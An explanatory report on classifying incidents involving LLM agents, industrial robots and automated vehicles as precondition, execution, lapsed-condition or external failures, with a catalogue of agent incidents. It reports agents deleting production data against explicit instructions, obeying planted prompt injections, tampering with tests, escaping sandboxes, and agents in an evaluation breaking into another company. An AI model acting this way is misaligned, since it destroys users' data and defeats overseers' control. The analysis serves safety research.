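# Precondition failures and execution failures in incidents involving AI agents, industrial robots and automated vehicles

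## The difference between starting wrongly and acting wrongly

A precondition failure is harm from an action that should not have begun, because something that had to be true beforehand was false. An execution failure is harm from an action that an automated system had good reason to begin but carried out wrongly. Researchers working on robot planning and proofs about computer programs have used versions of this distinction since at least the 1960s. Factory safety rules and regulations for self-driving cars also depend on it, mostly under other names.

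The difference matters most for machines that act with little supervision, and public records document harm done by three kinds of them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term LLM agent for software in which a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, chooses which tools to use and acts on what they return. Such an agent may run commands on a company's servers, delete mail or sign a payment. An industrial robot is a programmable arm, or sometimes a mobile platform, that welds, lifts, paints or assembles in place of a worker. An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving.

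A robot is told to pick up a cup from a table. If someone has moved the cup and a wine glass stands in its place, the gripper closes on the glass and breaks it. If the cup is there but belongs to a guest who asked that nobody touch it, the robot does something wrong even if it lifts the cup without spilling. If the cup is there and the robot may take it, but its fingers close too loosely, the cup falls. A better grip would prevent only the last failure, because in the other two cases the mistake is made before the arm moves.

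### Preconditions in planning and in proofs about programs

An early robot to plan with explicit preconditions was Shakey, a cart about the size of a small refrigerator that rolled between rooms at the Stanford Research Institute and pushed boxes around. Its planning program was STRIPS. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described every action to the program by a name, its preconditions and its effects. To push an object from one place to another, for example, the object has to be at the starting place and so does the robot. STRIPS kept its picture of the world as a list of logical statements, and it could use an action in a plan only where it could prove the action's preconditions from that list. The effects were some statements to strike out and some to add. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, described going through door d from room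 r1 to room r2 in roughly this form:

```
GOTHRU(d, r1, r2)
  Precondition:  INROOM(ROBOT, r1) and CONNECTS(d, r1, r2)
  Delete:        INROOM(ROBOT, any room)
  Add:           INROOM(ROBOT, r2)
```

Nothing here requires the door to be open. A year earlier, *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) had required an open door for nearly the same action. The omission is harmless in a small example, but it points to a lasting difficulty. Nobody can list everything that has to be true for an action to succeed, which AI researchers call the qualification problem. John McCarthy's example was a rowboat, which needs oars, rowlocks, oars that fit the rowlocks, and so on indefinitely. For anyone sorting accidents, this means that a condition nobody wrote down can still be a precondition, and that two reasonable people may draw up different lists.

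PDDL, the Planning Domain Description Language, describes actions the way STRIPS does. Drew McDermott released it in 1998, and it became a standard in planning research. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) gives a sample action for driving. The vehicle must be at the place of departure and have access to the destination. Its fuel must also be at a level that has another level below it, so a vehicle with an empty tank cannot leave.

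Computer scientists came to preconditions by asking how to prove that a program is correct. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the field to articles by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and C. A. R. Hoare in 1969. Hoare's article, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the Hoare triple, which textbooks now write as {P} C {Q}. P is the precondition, C is the program and Q describes the result. The triple means that if P is true before C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

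Hoare's example program divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y from x until less than y is left, and counting the subtractions. He proved, with no precondition, that any answer it gives is correct for whole numbers from zero upwards. But if y is zero, the program keeps subtracting zero forever. The proof still holds because the triple covers only runs that end, a limit Hoare pointed out himself. Guaranteeing an answer requires the precondition that y is greater than zero.

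The triple also shows where to look for a mistake. If P was true, C finished and Q is false, the mistake is in C. If P was false, a bad result is no evidence against C, and the fault lies with whoever or whatever started C. Hoare's rule for joining programs requires the result of one part to supply the precondition of the next, so a mistake in one step can appear in the following step as a false precondition. Where the fault lies in an accident may therefore depend on whether one examines the whole job (the task level) or the single action that did the harm (the step level), and a rule is needed for choosing between them.

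### Checking again while the plan runs

A planner can prove every precondition in advance and still be wrong about the robot's surroundings. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, recall that when Shakey carried out a plan, the result often differed from what the planner had predicted. Fikes had therefore written a second program, PLANEX, to supervise execution. For each point in a plan, PLANEX worked out a minimal set of statements that had to be true there for the rest of the plan to succeed. Before every step, it worked backwards from the end of the plan, looking for a set that it could prove from the robot's current information. It stopped if the goal was already true, jumped ahead if the set for a later step was true, and called STRIPS for a new plan if no set was true. Fikes described these sets as "similar in spirit" to the assertions in Floyd's method for verifying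 programs, so there was a link between robot planning and program verification by 1971.

In his worked example, the robot has to push three boxes together using a faulty map. The map puts one box in the wrong place, omits another and shows a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the missing box, photographs it, adds it to the map and sets off again. It discovers that two of the boxes are already side by side, so it drops the push that would have brought them together. Then it drives to the door, finds it shut and gets a new plan that takes it through two other doors.

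The robot recovers, but it had still set off through the door on a false precondition, because PLANEX had tested the condition against a map that was wrong. Fikes and Nilsson later conceded that the monitor made no allowance for sensor error. Whether a precondition was met depends on the state of the world, not on the system's record of it, so a robot can start wrongly even if it reasons flawlessly from its map.

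STRIPS also treated actions as instantaneous and assumed that only the robot's own plan changed anything, so it could not represent a condition that failed halfway through an action. PDDL2.1, as Fox and Long describe it, gives actions a duration and lets a modeller state whether a condition must hold at the start, throughout the time in between, or at the end. For instance, a truck must stay in place while a crane loads it. According to *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019), the "over all" condition excludes both endpoints, so a modeller who needs something to be true throughout an action, including its start and end, has to write it three times. Writing these conditions separately distinguishes a condition that was false at the start from one that became false later, which accident reports often fail to do.

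### Facts, permission and fitness for the setting

The preconditions in these planning examples are facts about the world, such as where a box is or how much fuel a truck has. Describing accidents requires two other kinds. The first is permission, which means that somebody with authority over the thing has allowed the action. The robot lacked permission in the case of the guest's cup. The second is fitness for the setting, which means that the system is acting in conditions its makers built it for. A kitchen robot whose fingers grip only when dry should not reach for a cup in a sink full of water, even if the cup is there and its owner wants it lifted.

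All of these could be called facts in a broad sense, but separating them is useful in practice because each is established differently. A camera can show whether a cup is on the table, but a person must decide whether the robot may take it, and the limits of the setting are useful only if someone has defined them in advance.

The best-known precondition in factories is lockout/tagout. Before anyone works on a machine, workers cut it off from its energy, lock it in that state and label it. The US version is *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a rule from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. The rule requires a physical device, such as a circuit breaker or a valve, to cut off the energy, so pressing the stop button does not count. The lock then physically holds the breaker or valve in the safe position. A tag is only a warning, and employers must teach workers that tags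 "may evoke a false sense of security."

The OSHA rule sets conditions for starting two actions, the repair and the restart. Before touching the machine to repair it, the worker must verify that the isolation has worked, which is a check on a fact. The restart requires both a check on a fact and a permission. Someone must check that everybody is out of the way, and each employee must remove their own lock, with a narrow exception for when that employee is away from the site. If energy could build up again during the repair, the worker must keep verifying the isolation until the job is done or the danger has passed. The rule mostly doesn't cover normal production, unless a worker has to bypass a guard or reach into the danger zone.

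OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the agency's technical manual, describes an accident that shows what can happen without a lock. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent its signal, and the robot resumed its programmed path and struck the worker. The sensor and the arm both worked as designed, but no part of the system checked the precondition for restarting, which was that nobody stood within reach. The manual also warns that water, heat or dust can make a robot fail in a place it was not built for, so a suitable setting is another precondition in factories.

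An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, including roads, weather and speeds. J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE, defines the term, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the definition with a note that the limits can concern place, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic. The glossary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and with good lane markings. If such a feature switches itself on in a snowstorm, it has started wrongly, even if it then steers well.

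Regulators have begun to require manufacturers to write these limits down. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a draft United Nations regulation that requires manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle must also detect when the conditions stop holding during a drive and reach a safe state, by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk.

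The same preconditions apply to LLM agents, but they are less strictly defined. For example, an agent may need to know whether a database is the test copy or the live one, whether the user has approved a deletion, and whether anyone intended it to work near live systems at all. This information may be in a configuration file or in a sentence the user typed an hour earlier.

### Precondition failure, execution failure, lapsed condition, external cause

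A precondition failure is harm from an action that began while at least one of its preconditions was unmet. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of another company, SaaStr, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to Wang and colleagues, the user had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. The agent's commands worked, but one precondition, permission to run them, was unmet.

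An execution failure occurs when a system starts an action with its preconditions met, then carries it out wrongly and causes harm. For example, a robot arm has the right part, an empty work area and a valid start command, but its gripper gives way and throws the part at someone. An accident with both an unmet precondition and poor execution is counted by convention as a precondition failure, which somewhat raises the share of precondition failures in any count.

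A lapsed condition is a precondition that was true when an action started but stopped being true while the action was running. In another case in the OSHA manual, a worker entered the restricted space of a material-handling robot during automatic operation, and the robot pinned the worker against a post. If the space was empty when the cycle began, as seems likely, the robot started properly but kept moving after the worker's entry had made that unsafe. Lapsed conditions get their own category because neither "started wrongly" nor "moved wrongly" quite describes such a case.

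Harm has an external cause when neither the system's start nor its execution explains it. For example, a driver fails to brake and hits an automated car stopped at a red light. The automated car appears in the crash record even though it did nothing to cause the crash.

Lapsed conditions are easy to confuse with a system's loss of information. Wang and colleagues mention an assistant built on the OpenClaw software whose user had told it only to suggest deletions. When the assistant compacted its context, shortening its running record of the conversation to save space, it lost the instruction and then deleted more than 200 emails. No condition had lapsed, because the user had never allowed deletion and never changed the instruction. Only the assistant's copy of the instruction was lost, so at the step level the deletions are a precondition failure.

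### What a check at the start can catch

The distinction is useful because safeguards act at different times. A start check is any check made before an action begins, such as a person's approval, an interlock that keeps a robot from moving while a gate is open, or a test that the target is the right one. Run-time monitoring means watching an action while it runs, with the power to stop it. Of the four categories, a start check can catch only precondition failures. If the gripper fails or the worker walks in after the action begins, every precondition was true at the start, so an accurate check would have passed. Monitoring might still stop the arm if it is fast enough.

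If most harm comes from actions that should never have begun, approvals and interlocks could prevent much of it. If most arises during execution, an organisation could approve every action with great care and still prevent little. Even for precondition failures, this argument shows only what a start check could catch, and evidence is needed to show how well such checks work in practice. To catch a failure, the check has to test the condition that is actually false, and test it against the real state of the world, which PLANEX did not do with its closed door.

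No published study appears to have applied this split to LLM agents, industrial robots and automated vehicles together. Record keepers have sorted incidents for other purposes, for example by root cause or type of injury. Anyone estimating the share of incidents in each category therefore has to recode the records' categories into these four, state the rule used, and give a range to account for ambiguous cases.

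## How to classify an incident report, and the cases that resist it

Anyone who recodes incident records needs a rule strict enough that two coders, whether people or models, would usually put the same report in the same category. Six questions, taken in order, settle most reports:

1. Which action did the harm? The coder names the smallest step that someone could have separately refused. If the harm came from something the system should have done and didn't, the action is the larger one already under way, such as driving. If the system played no part, the coder skips to question 5.
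2. What had to be true before that action began? The answer may include facts, permissions and limits on the setting.
3. Was each condition true at the start? If any was false, the incident is a precondition failure.
4. Did a condition stop being true while the action ran? If so, the incident is a lapsed condition.
5. Did the harm come from something other than the system's start or execution? If so, it has an external cause.
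6. Does the report contain enough to tell? If it does, what remains is an execution failure. If it doesn't, the report stays unclassified, and the coder notes which categories are still possible.

A coder who cannot answer one of the earlier questions goes straight to the last.

### An assistant deletes the wrong invoices

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an LLM agent with access to the company's files to delete the invoices that customers have paid. The agent deletes 40 invoices one at a time, and 12 of them turn out to be unpaid.

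The harmful action was deleting those 12 files. The mistake may have arisen earlier, when the assistant read the ledger, but reading it didn't destroy anything.

Before each deletion, the customer had to have paid, the bookkeeper had to have allowed the deletion, and the assistant had to be fit for work on live files. An expired software licence would not count as a precondition, because it has nothing to do with the loss. Neither would "the deletion will go well", because it is a prediction about the action. A coder who accepted predictions as preconditions could call every accident a precondition failure. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, similarly ask engineers who use STPA, a method for finding dangerous behaviour in a design, to state the situation in which the behaviour is dangerous. For example, an engineer may write that an aircraft's automatic brakes come on during a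 normal takeoff. It is a mistake to write only that the brakes come on and cause a collision, because this leaves out the situation.

The 12 invoices were unpaid at the start, so the payment condition was false. Deleting them was also not permitted, because the bookkeeper had allowed the deletion of paid invoices only. The coder can therefore classify the incident as a precondition failure without checking further.

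With different facts, the coder would have chosen a category further down the list. If a single command took an hour to erase a whole archive, and a bank reversed a customer's payment ten minutes in, the incident would be a lapsed condition. If a colleague's forgotten clean-up program deleted the 12 invoices while the assistant was working on other files, the cause would be external, even if everyone in the office blamed the assistant. If all 40 invoices had been paid, but the assistant's software crashed during a deletion and scrambled the index to the unpaid invoices, the incident would be an execution failure.

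A news story might reveal only that an AI assistant "wiped a company's invoices", a description that fits all four categories. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, say an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. Public reports seldom include these. Better-organised records also have gaps. Limmen, van Broekhuizen and colleagues (2026), in *Causes and types of voluntarily reported unintentional medication discrepancies in care transitions*, studied Dutch reports of errors in patients' medication lists. They kept 992 reports and excluded 186 that contained too little information to determine a cause.

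Excluding reports that lack detail simplifies the count but can bias it. Suppose 100 reports include 50 precondition failures, 30 other incidents and 20 that nobody can classify. The true share of precondition failures is then between 50% and 70%. Dropping the 20 gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, which is correct for all 100 only if the unclear reports divide the same way as the clear ones. They may not, since one reason a report lacks detail is that nobody investigated what was true before the incident.

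### The same event at task level and at step level

The invoice incident is a precondition failure if each deletion counts as an action. If the action is the whole job, it is an execution failure, because the job went badly after starting with its preconditions met. The bookkeeper was entitled to ask, there were paid invoices to delete, and the assistant was fit for office work. In a catalogue full of similar cases, this choice of unit could change the share of precondition failures from almost none to almost all.

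Leveson and Thomas found the same effect with aircraft brakes. If braking is one continuous action, STPA classifies releasing the brakes before the aircraft has slowed as an action "stopped too soon". If the controller sends separate commands to start and stop braking, the same fault is a stop command given too early. They point out that the analysis covers the problem either way, which is enough for engineers who want to find every danger, but not for someone who wants to count the incidents in each category.

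The difficulty goes deeper than two levels, because steps contain smaller steps. When the robot's fingers close too loosely and the cup falls, a coder could split the action into closing the fingers and raising the arm. Raising the arm requires a firm grip, which the robot lacks, so the drop becomes a precondition failure. The coder could also split closing the fingers into running the motor and stopping it. The stop command comes before the fingers are tight, so its precondition isn't met either. This is expected from Hoare's rule for joining programs. With enough splitting, nearly any execution failure becomes a precondition failure of some smaller step, so the final share of precondition failures depends mostly on how finely the coder splits the actions.

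### Where to stop dividing

The most useful place to stop dividing an action is at the smallest step that someone could have refused separately. A step qualifies if the system issues it as its own command and a person or a checking program could have blocked that command without leaving anything half done. The check need not have existed, as long as the system had a point where one could have been added.

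The assistant issued a separate command for each invoice, so the bookkeeper could have blocked one deletion and allowed the rest. Deleting the unpaid invoices is therefore still a precondition failure. If the robot treats "pick up the cup" as one command, stopping it midway would leave the cup in the air. Such a stop would be run-time monitoring, so dropping the cup is still an execution failure.

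This stopping point is practical because a start check needs a moment before the step and a decision about that step alone. Coding whole tasks hides such moments. Nobody would have refused the bookkeeper's job as a whole, but anyone who saw "unpaid" beside an invoice would have refused to delete it. Coding smaller movements means assuming decisions that nobody had a chance to make.

The classification depends partly on where engineers end one command and begin the next. If a manufacturer adds a pause after the fingers close so that the robot can measure its grip, the lift becomes a separate step that someone could refuse, and the same dropped cup changes from an execution failure to a precondition failure. The change is partly justified, because the pause creates a place for a start check that the other robot lacks. But this dependence on design weakens comparisons. An agent may issue hundreds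 of separate commands in one job, while a car adjusts its steering continuously. If agents have a higher share of precondition failures than cars, part of the difference may come from how their makers divided the work. Coders can reduce this problem by classifying incidents at both the task and step levels where reports allow, and showing how much the share of precondition failures differs between the two.

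Another objection is that software can check a motor a thousand times a second, so every pulse of current is a step it could refuse. The test of whether a refusal leaves anything half done settles most of these cases, but it is hard to apply to scripts. Suppose the assistant writes a program to delete paid invoices and starts it with a single command. If the program lists the files before deleting any, the coder can ask whether the list was right. If it picks each file as it goes, there was no list to inspect at the start and sensible coders could disagree, so the report belongs in the range rather than in either category.

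A third complaint is that someone who has to approve 40 deletions will probably stop reading after the first few. That is a good reason to doubt approvals as a safeguard, but it doesn't change where an approval step could have been placed.

### Hidden facts, human starters, planted instructions and mixed causes

Sometimes nobody could have known that a condition was unmet. Suppose the ledger listed an invoice as paid, but the customer's bank had reversed the payment overnight and had not yet told the company. The deletion is still a precondition failure, because the coder classifies by the actual state of the payment. Leveson and Thomas likewise require the description of an unsafe command to give the actual situation, and they place a controller's false belief among the causes. This classification does not imply that the assistant was to blame. The coder should still note that the fact was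 hidden, because a start check that consulted the same ledger would have allowed the deletion.

In other cases a person starts the action and the machine works as designed. For example, a technician presses the start button while a colleague is inside the robot's fence, and the arm hits the colleague. This is a precondition failure rather than an externally caused incident, because the arm's movement did the harm and began with someone in reach. STPA gives some support for treating people and machines alike here. Leveson and Thomas use the same table for a flight crew as for software, with entries such as a crew switching off the brake controller while the aircraft still needs its anti-skid function. The coder separately records who pressed the button, because that matters for choosing a remedy.

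An attacker can also plant the instruction. Suppose an email from a supplier contains a hidden line telling the assistant to delete every invoice, and the assistant obeys. This is a precondition failure because the assistant deleted the invoices without permission from anyone with authority over them. Wang and colleagues avoid choosing between the agent and the attacker by giving each incident two labels. One gives the root cause, in this case that the agent followed text from an untrusted channel as if it were an instruction, and the other gives the type of adversary, if any. With both labels, a reader can see the share of precondition failures with and without planted instructions, which is useful if a catalogue contains many staged attacks.

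An incident is harder to classify when an attacker altered a tool before the assistant used it, so that the assistant gives a proper command and the tool does something else. This is a precondition failure if the tool counts as part of the assistant's surroundings, because the precondition that the tool was genuine was false. It is an execution failure if the tool counts as part of the assistant. The first reading fits the rule better, because someone could have inspected the tool before the command, but a coder should mark the case as doubtful.

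Finally, many incidents have several causes. Smits, Groenewegen and colleagues (2009), in *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments*, traced 522 events in Dutch hospitals to 845 root causes. Half of the events had one cause, 39% had two, and the rest had three or four. The analyst kept asking why until there was no more objective information, and left out the reporters' guesses. Ezell and colleagues likewise find that a single planted instruction can involve both a weakness in the system's design and a malicious web page.

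To count incidents, record keepers must assign each one to a single category, and they have done so in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues use the cause closest to the agent's decision, so deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the task was unclear. The Dutch medication database that Limmen and colleagues used assigns an incident that fits several phases to the phase in which it began. The same incident could easily fall into different categories under the two conventions. This report counts an incident with both an unmet precondition and poor execution as a precondition failure, so coders should also recount these incidents as execution failures and give both totals.

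### How the split compares with STPA

STPA stands for System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Engineers who use it list the commands that each controller in a system can give, whether the controller is a program or a person, and then look for situations in which a command would be dangerous. They call the result an unsafe control action. According to Leveson and Thomas, a control action can be unsafe in four ways, and the list is "provably complete":

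- The controller does not give the command.
- It gives the command.
- It gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops the command too soon or continues it for too long.

Aircraft brakes show how these translate into the split:

| What the brake controller does | Category in the split |
|---|---|
| Brakes during takeoff | Precondition failure |
| Brakes before the wheels touch the ground | Precondition failure |
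| Brakes too weakly after landing | Execution failure |
| Releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed | Execution failure |
| Keeps braking after the need has passed | Lapsed condition or execution failure |
| Brakes too late after landing | Execution failure of the landing |
| Never brakes after landing | Execution failure of the landing |

STPA puts braking during takeoff and braking too weakly after landing in the same type, because in both cases the controller gives a command that leads to danger. In this report's split, the first is a precondition failure and the second is an execution failure. Leveson and Thomas list too much, too little and the wrong direction as subtypes, so a detailed STPA record could be recoded as a precondition or execution failure, but not a record that contains only the main type.

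Late and missing commands are the hardest to classify as precondition or execution failures. No step began when it should have, so a coder has no step whose preconditions can be checked. For the first question, the coder therefore considers the larger action, in this case the landing, but this means classifying these incidents at the task level again. The problem is particularly important for vehicles, since a car that never brakes for a pedestrian has failed by omission.

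STPA also covers execution failures, in which a command was correct when the controller gave it but a valve, motor or network carried it out badly. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, has since rearranged the analysis of causes into four classes, according to which parts of the loop between controller and machine behave safely and which don't. Neither version shows what share of failures is of each kind. STPA is a worst-case method, so engineers record a dangerous command even if a safeguard would normally catch it, and they don't estimate how often it would occur.

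### How it compares with slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason also used questions in a fixed order, to classify human errors by intention. The first is whether the person meant to act at all, the second is whether the actions went as planned, and the third is whether they achieved their purpose (Reason, 2008, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*). An error is a slip or a lapse if the actions did not go as planned, and a mistake if they did but the plan was inadequate. *What do family physicians consider an error?* describes a slip, in Reason's terms, as an observable action usually due to a failure of attention, and a lapse as internal and involving memory.

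Reason illustrates the types with hospital examples. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip. A nurse who gives a dose late has a lapse. A junior doctor who doesn't know that patients with kidney disease need an adjusted dose makes a mistake.

Reason's distinction between slips and mistakes does not always match the split between execution and precondition failures. Reason compares what people did with what they intended, while the split depends on whether the conditions an action requires were met when it started. The junior doctor's error is a mistake in Reason's terms and also a precondition failure, because the usual dose requires a patient without kidney disease. But Reason also describes train drivers who see a red signal as green because they are used to a green one at that spot. He places this failure of recognition among the slips and lapses, which he calls execution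 problems. Under the split, it is a precondition failure, because driving past the signal requires a green light and the light was red.

For this reason, a label such as "slip" in an accident record does not settle the category. Reason's 1990 definition, quoted in the course slides *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, includes failures of execution "regardless of whether or not the plan which guided them was adequate". The word "lapse" can also mislead, because Reason uses it for a failure of memory, whereas a lapsed condition is a change in the world. *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy* describes the "preconditions for unsafe acts" in HFACS, a scheme that began in aviation, as background conditions such as poor lighting or bad communication. These make an error more likely, but they are not necessarily conditions that had to be true before an action could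 begin.

The Eindhoven Classification Model, a hospital scheme that Smits and colleagues used, builds on Reason's work and comes closer to the split. It has separate codes for "verification", which means assessing a situation before an intervention starts, and for "monitoring" while the intervention continues. Failing to check a patient's wristband is a verification error. But the "intervention" code covers both faulty planning and faulty execution, and "external" means only that the cause lay outside the department or organisation, so a laboratory worker's failure to enter a test result is external to the emergency department.

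Even a promising label can mean different things in different studies. Limmen and colleagues applied the same model to medication reconciliation, which is itself a check, since staff compare a patient's actual medicines with the hospital's list. They coded errors made during the comparison as verification, and failures in the surrounding procedure, such as relying on outdated information, as intervention. Verification errors made up 49.6% of the incidents. It would be badly wrong to read that figure as the share of precondition failures, because in many of those errors staff did the task itself badly. Recoding has to start from what the original coders put under a label rather than from the label's name.

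### Measuring whether coders agree

A rule may look clear to its author and still produce different answers from different coders. The usual test is to have two coders classify the same reports independently. The simplest result is the percentage on which they agree, but some agreement would arise even if both were guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
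```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of babies' heart rates as abnormal or normal. The calculation would be the same for two coders sorting incidents into precondition failures and everything else.

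| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Doctors A and C agree on 6 + 11 = 17 recordings, or 85%. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each kept their own overall proportions but assigned the labels at random. A calls 30% abnormal and C calls 45% abnormal, so both would say "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of cases and "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5%, for a total of 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest interpreting kappa in terms of disagreements. Here, the doctors disagreed about 31% as often as expected by chance. With only 20 recordings, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.38 to 1.00.

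Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most incidents, if one category dominates. Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents. Both label the same 90 as precondition failures, and each labels a different 5 as something else. They agree on 90% of the incidents, but because each labels 95% of them precondition failures, they would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance. Kappa is therefore about −0.05. The coders have not shown that they can identify the same exceptions. A lopsided collection of incidents could easily produce this result, so a study should publish the full table of both coders' labels along with the kappa.

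Verbal labels for kappa values add little to the numbers. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* gives a widely used scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", and calls the categories arbitrary. Limmen and colleagues described their kappa of 0.62 as moderate, while Smits and colleagues described 0.63 as substantial.

The two coders in the medication study agreed on 73.5% of the reports. An earlier reliability test by the Smits group gave a kappa of 0.70 for the main type of cause but only 0.45 for the number of causes in an event. Coders apparently found it easier to name a cause than to decide how many there were, which suggests that the choice of unit will also make it harder to separate precondition failures from execution failures. In Wang and colleagues' study, two language models labelled agent incidents with kappas between 0.65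 and 0.88, depending on the label.

Cohen's kappa also requires each report to have exactly one category. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* describes a study that met this requirement by comparing only the main category of each report, so the figure excludes any disagreement about further causes. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, avoid this limit by comparing the coders' yes-or-no decisions about whether each category applies and pooling the results into a single kappa. A coder could then mark an incident as both a precondition failure and an execution failure, and the statistic would cover both decisions.

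Two coders can have a good kappa and still report quite different totals. In the obstetricians' table, kappa is 0.69, but A judges 30% of the recordings abnormal and C judges 45% abnormal. If they had been classifying incidents, one would have reported that under a third were precondition failures and the other that nearly half were. The published range should therefore include each coder's share, as well as the best and worst cases for the unclassified reports.

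## LLM agents: catalogues built from news reports and post-mortems

Most public knowledge of harm by LLM agents comes from news stories, company post-mortems and users' complaints. The catalogue that Wang and colleagues compiled from such reports suits the split between precondition and execution failures better than most catalogues do. It records why each agent's action did harm and separates harm in real use ("in the wild") from demonstrations by researchers.

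### From 253 reports to 199 incidents

Wang and colleagues had LLM agents search the web in six rounds. In the first round, eight agents worked from written briefs, each covering one area where people use agents. The later rounds mostly used fixed queries that other researchers can repeat. An event qualified if an LLM agent took an action through a tool, the action caused harm or gave an attacker what they wanted, and the first report appeared between January 2025 and October 2026. The searches found 253 incidents.

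A separate agent then compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's post-mortem, a security advisory or the victim's own account. It verified 244 incidents, 168 without changes and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven other records remained unconfirmed, and two contradicted their sources.

One of the two contradicted records shows the risk of coding incidents from headlines. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. The newspaper's sources said that the production company had let the agent onto its server, according to *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026). The story spread under headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised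 AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup. TV4 postponed the premiere to 2027. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported the denial five days after the first English-language stories.

A coder who had read only the first headlines would have recorded a precondition failure by an agent. If TV4 is right, there was no agent incident. Some doubt remains because TV4's programme director denied that an agent had "acted independently", and Landymore thought this did not rule out AI altogether.

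Wang and colleagues kept 199 of the 244 verified incidents, selecting those that were caused by an action the agent chose and that they could reproduce without training a new model. They excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and agents that did what a malicious owner wanted. Only 29 of the 199 incidents rest on news stories alone. Because the selection removed incidents with an external cause, it affects the split between precondition and execution failures, and the catalogue can't show how often agents are blamed for harm that something else caused.

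Two models from different companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, labelled each incident from a summary of the report. Their labels differed in at least one category for 134 incidents, and a third model resolved most of those. Kappa ranged from 0.88 for the type of adversary down to 0.65 for whether an agent's decision had caused the harm, which is one of the questions that determined eligibility. One of the researchers also reviewed 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the final adversary and root cause labels for all of them.

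### Planted instructions lead the catalogue but not the harm

Each incident has one of nine root causes. For the 72 incidents of harm in the wild, Wang and colleagues give counts for only five of the nine.

| Root cause | What the agent did, or what happened to it | All 199 | In the wild (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | Followed text in a web page, email or other untrusted source | 82 | 2 |
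| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Left its scope, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, path, recipient, amount or unit | 25 | 23 |
| Untrusted component | Used a tool or package that was malicious or had changed after approval | 21 | Not given |
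| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 8 | 7 |
| Fabrication | Stated false facts that someone relied on | 6 | Not given |
| Failure escalation | Made an error worse while trying to recover from it | 2 | Not given |
| Manipulation | Gave in to a person or another agent in conversation | 1 | Not given |

Planted instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection, are by far the largest cause in the whole pool, with 82 of 199 incidents, but they account for only two incidents in the wild. The difference comes from who produced the reports. The pool includes 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, 76 of them prompt injections. Another 28 incidents come from vendors' own evaluations and 10 from reports on attack campaigns. Researchers look for attacks and publish the ones that work, so a catalogue of their findings mostly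 shows what attackers could do.

Of the 72 incidents in the wild, 62 had no attacker. The most common harm was lost data (32 incidents), followed by disclosed data and containment breaches (10 each). Incidents without an attacker also account for most of the catalogue's growth, rising from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59.

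Some incidents that did harm "in the wild" began as evaluations. Wang and colleagues place 21 of the 27 goal-overreach incidents in vendor evaluations and six elsewhere. Ten of the 27 did harm in the wild, so at least four of those ten must have started as evaluations and then affected someone outside. The best-known example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face without any attacker directing them.

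### Recoding the 72 incidents

The shares below are a recoding. The rule is to move each root cause as a block into the category that fits most of its definition, one harmful step at a time. The blocks go in from the easiest to defend to the hardest:

```
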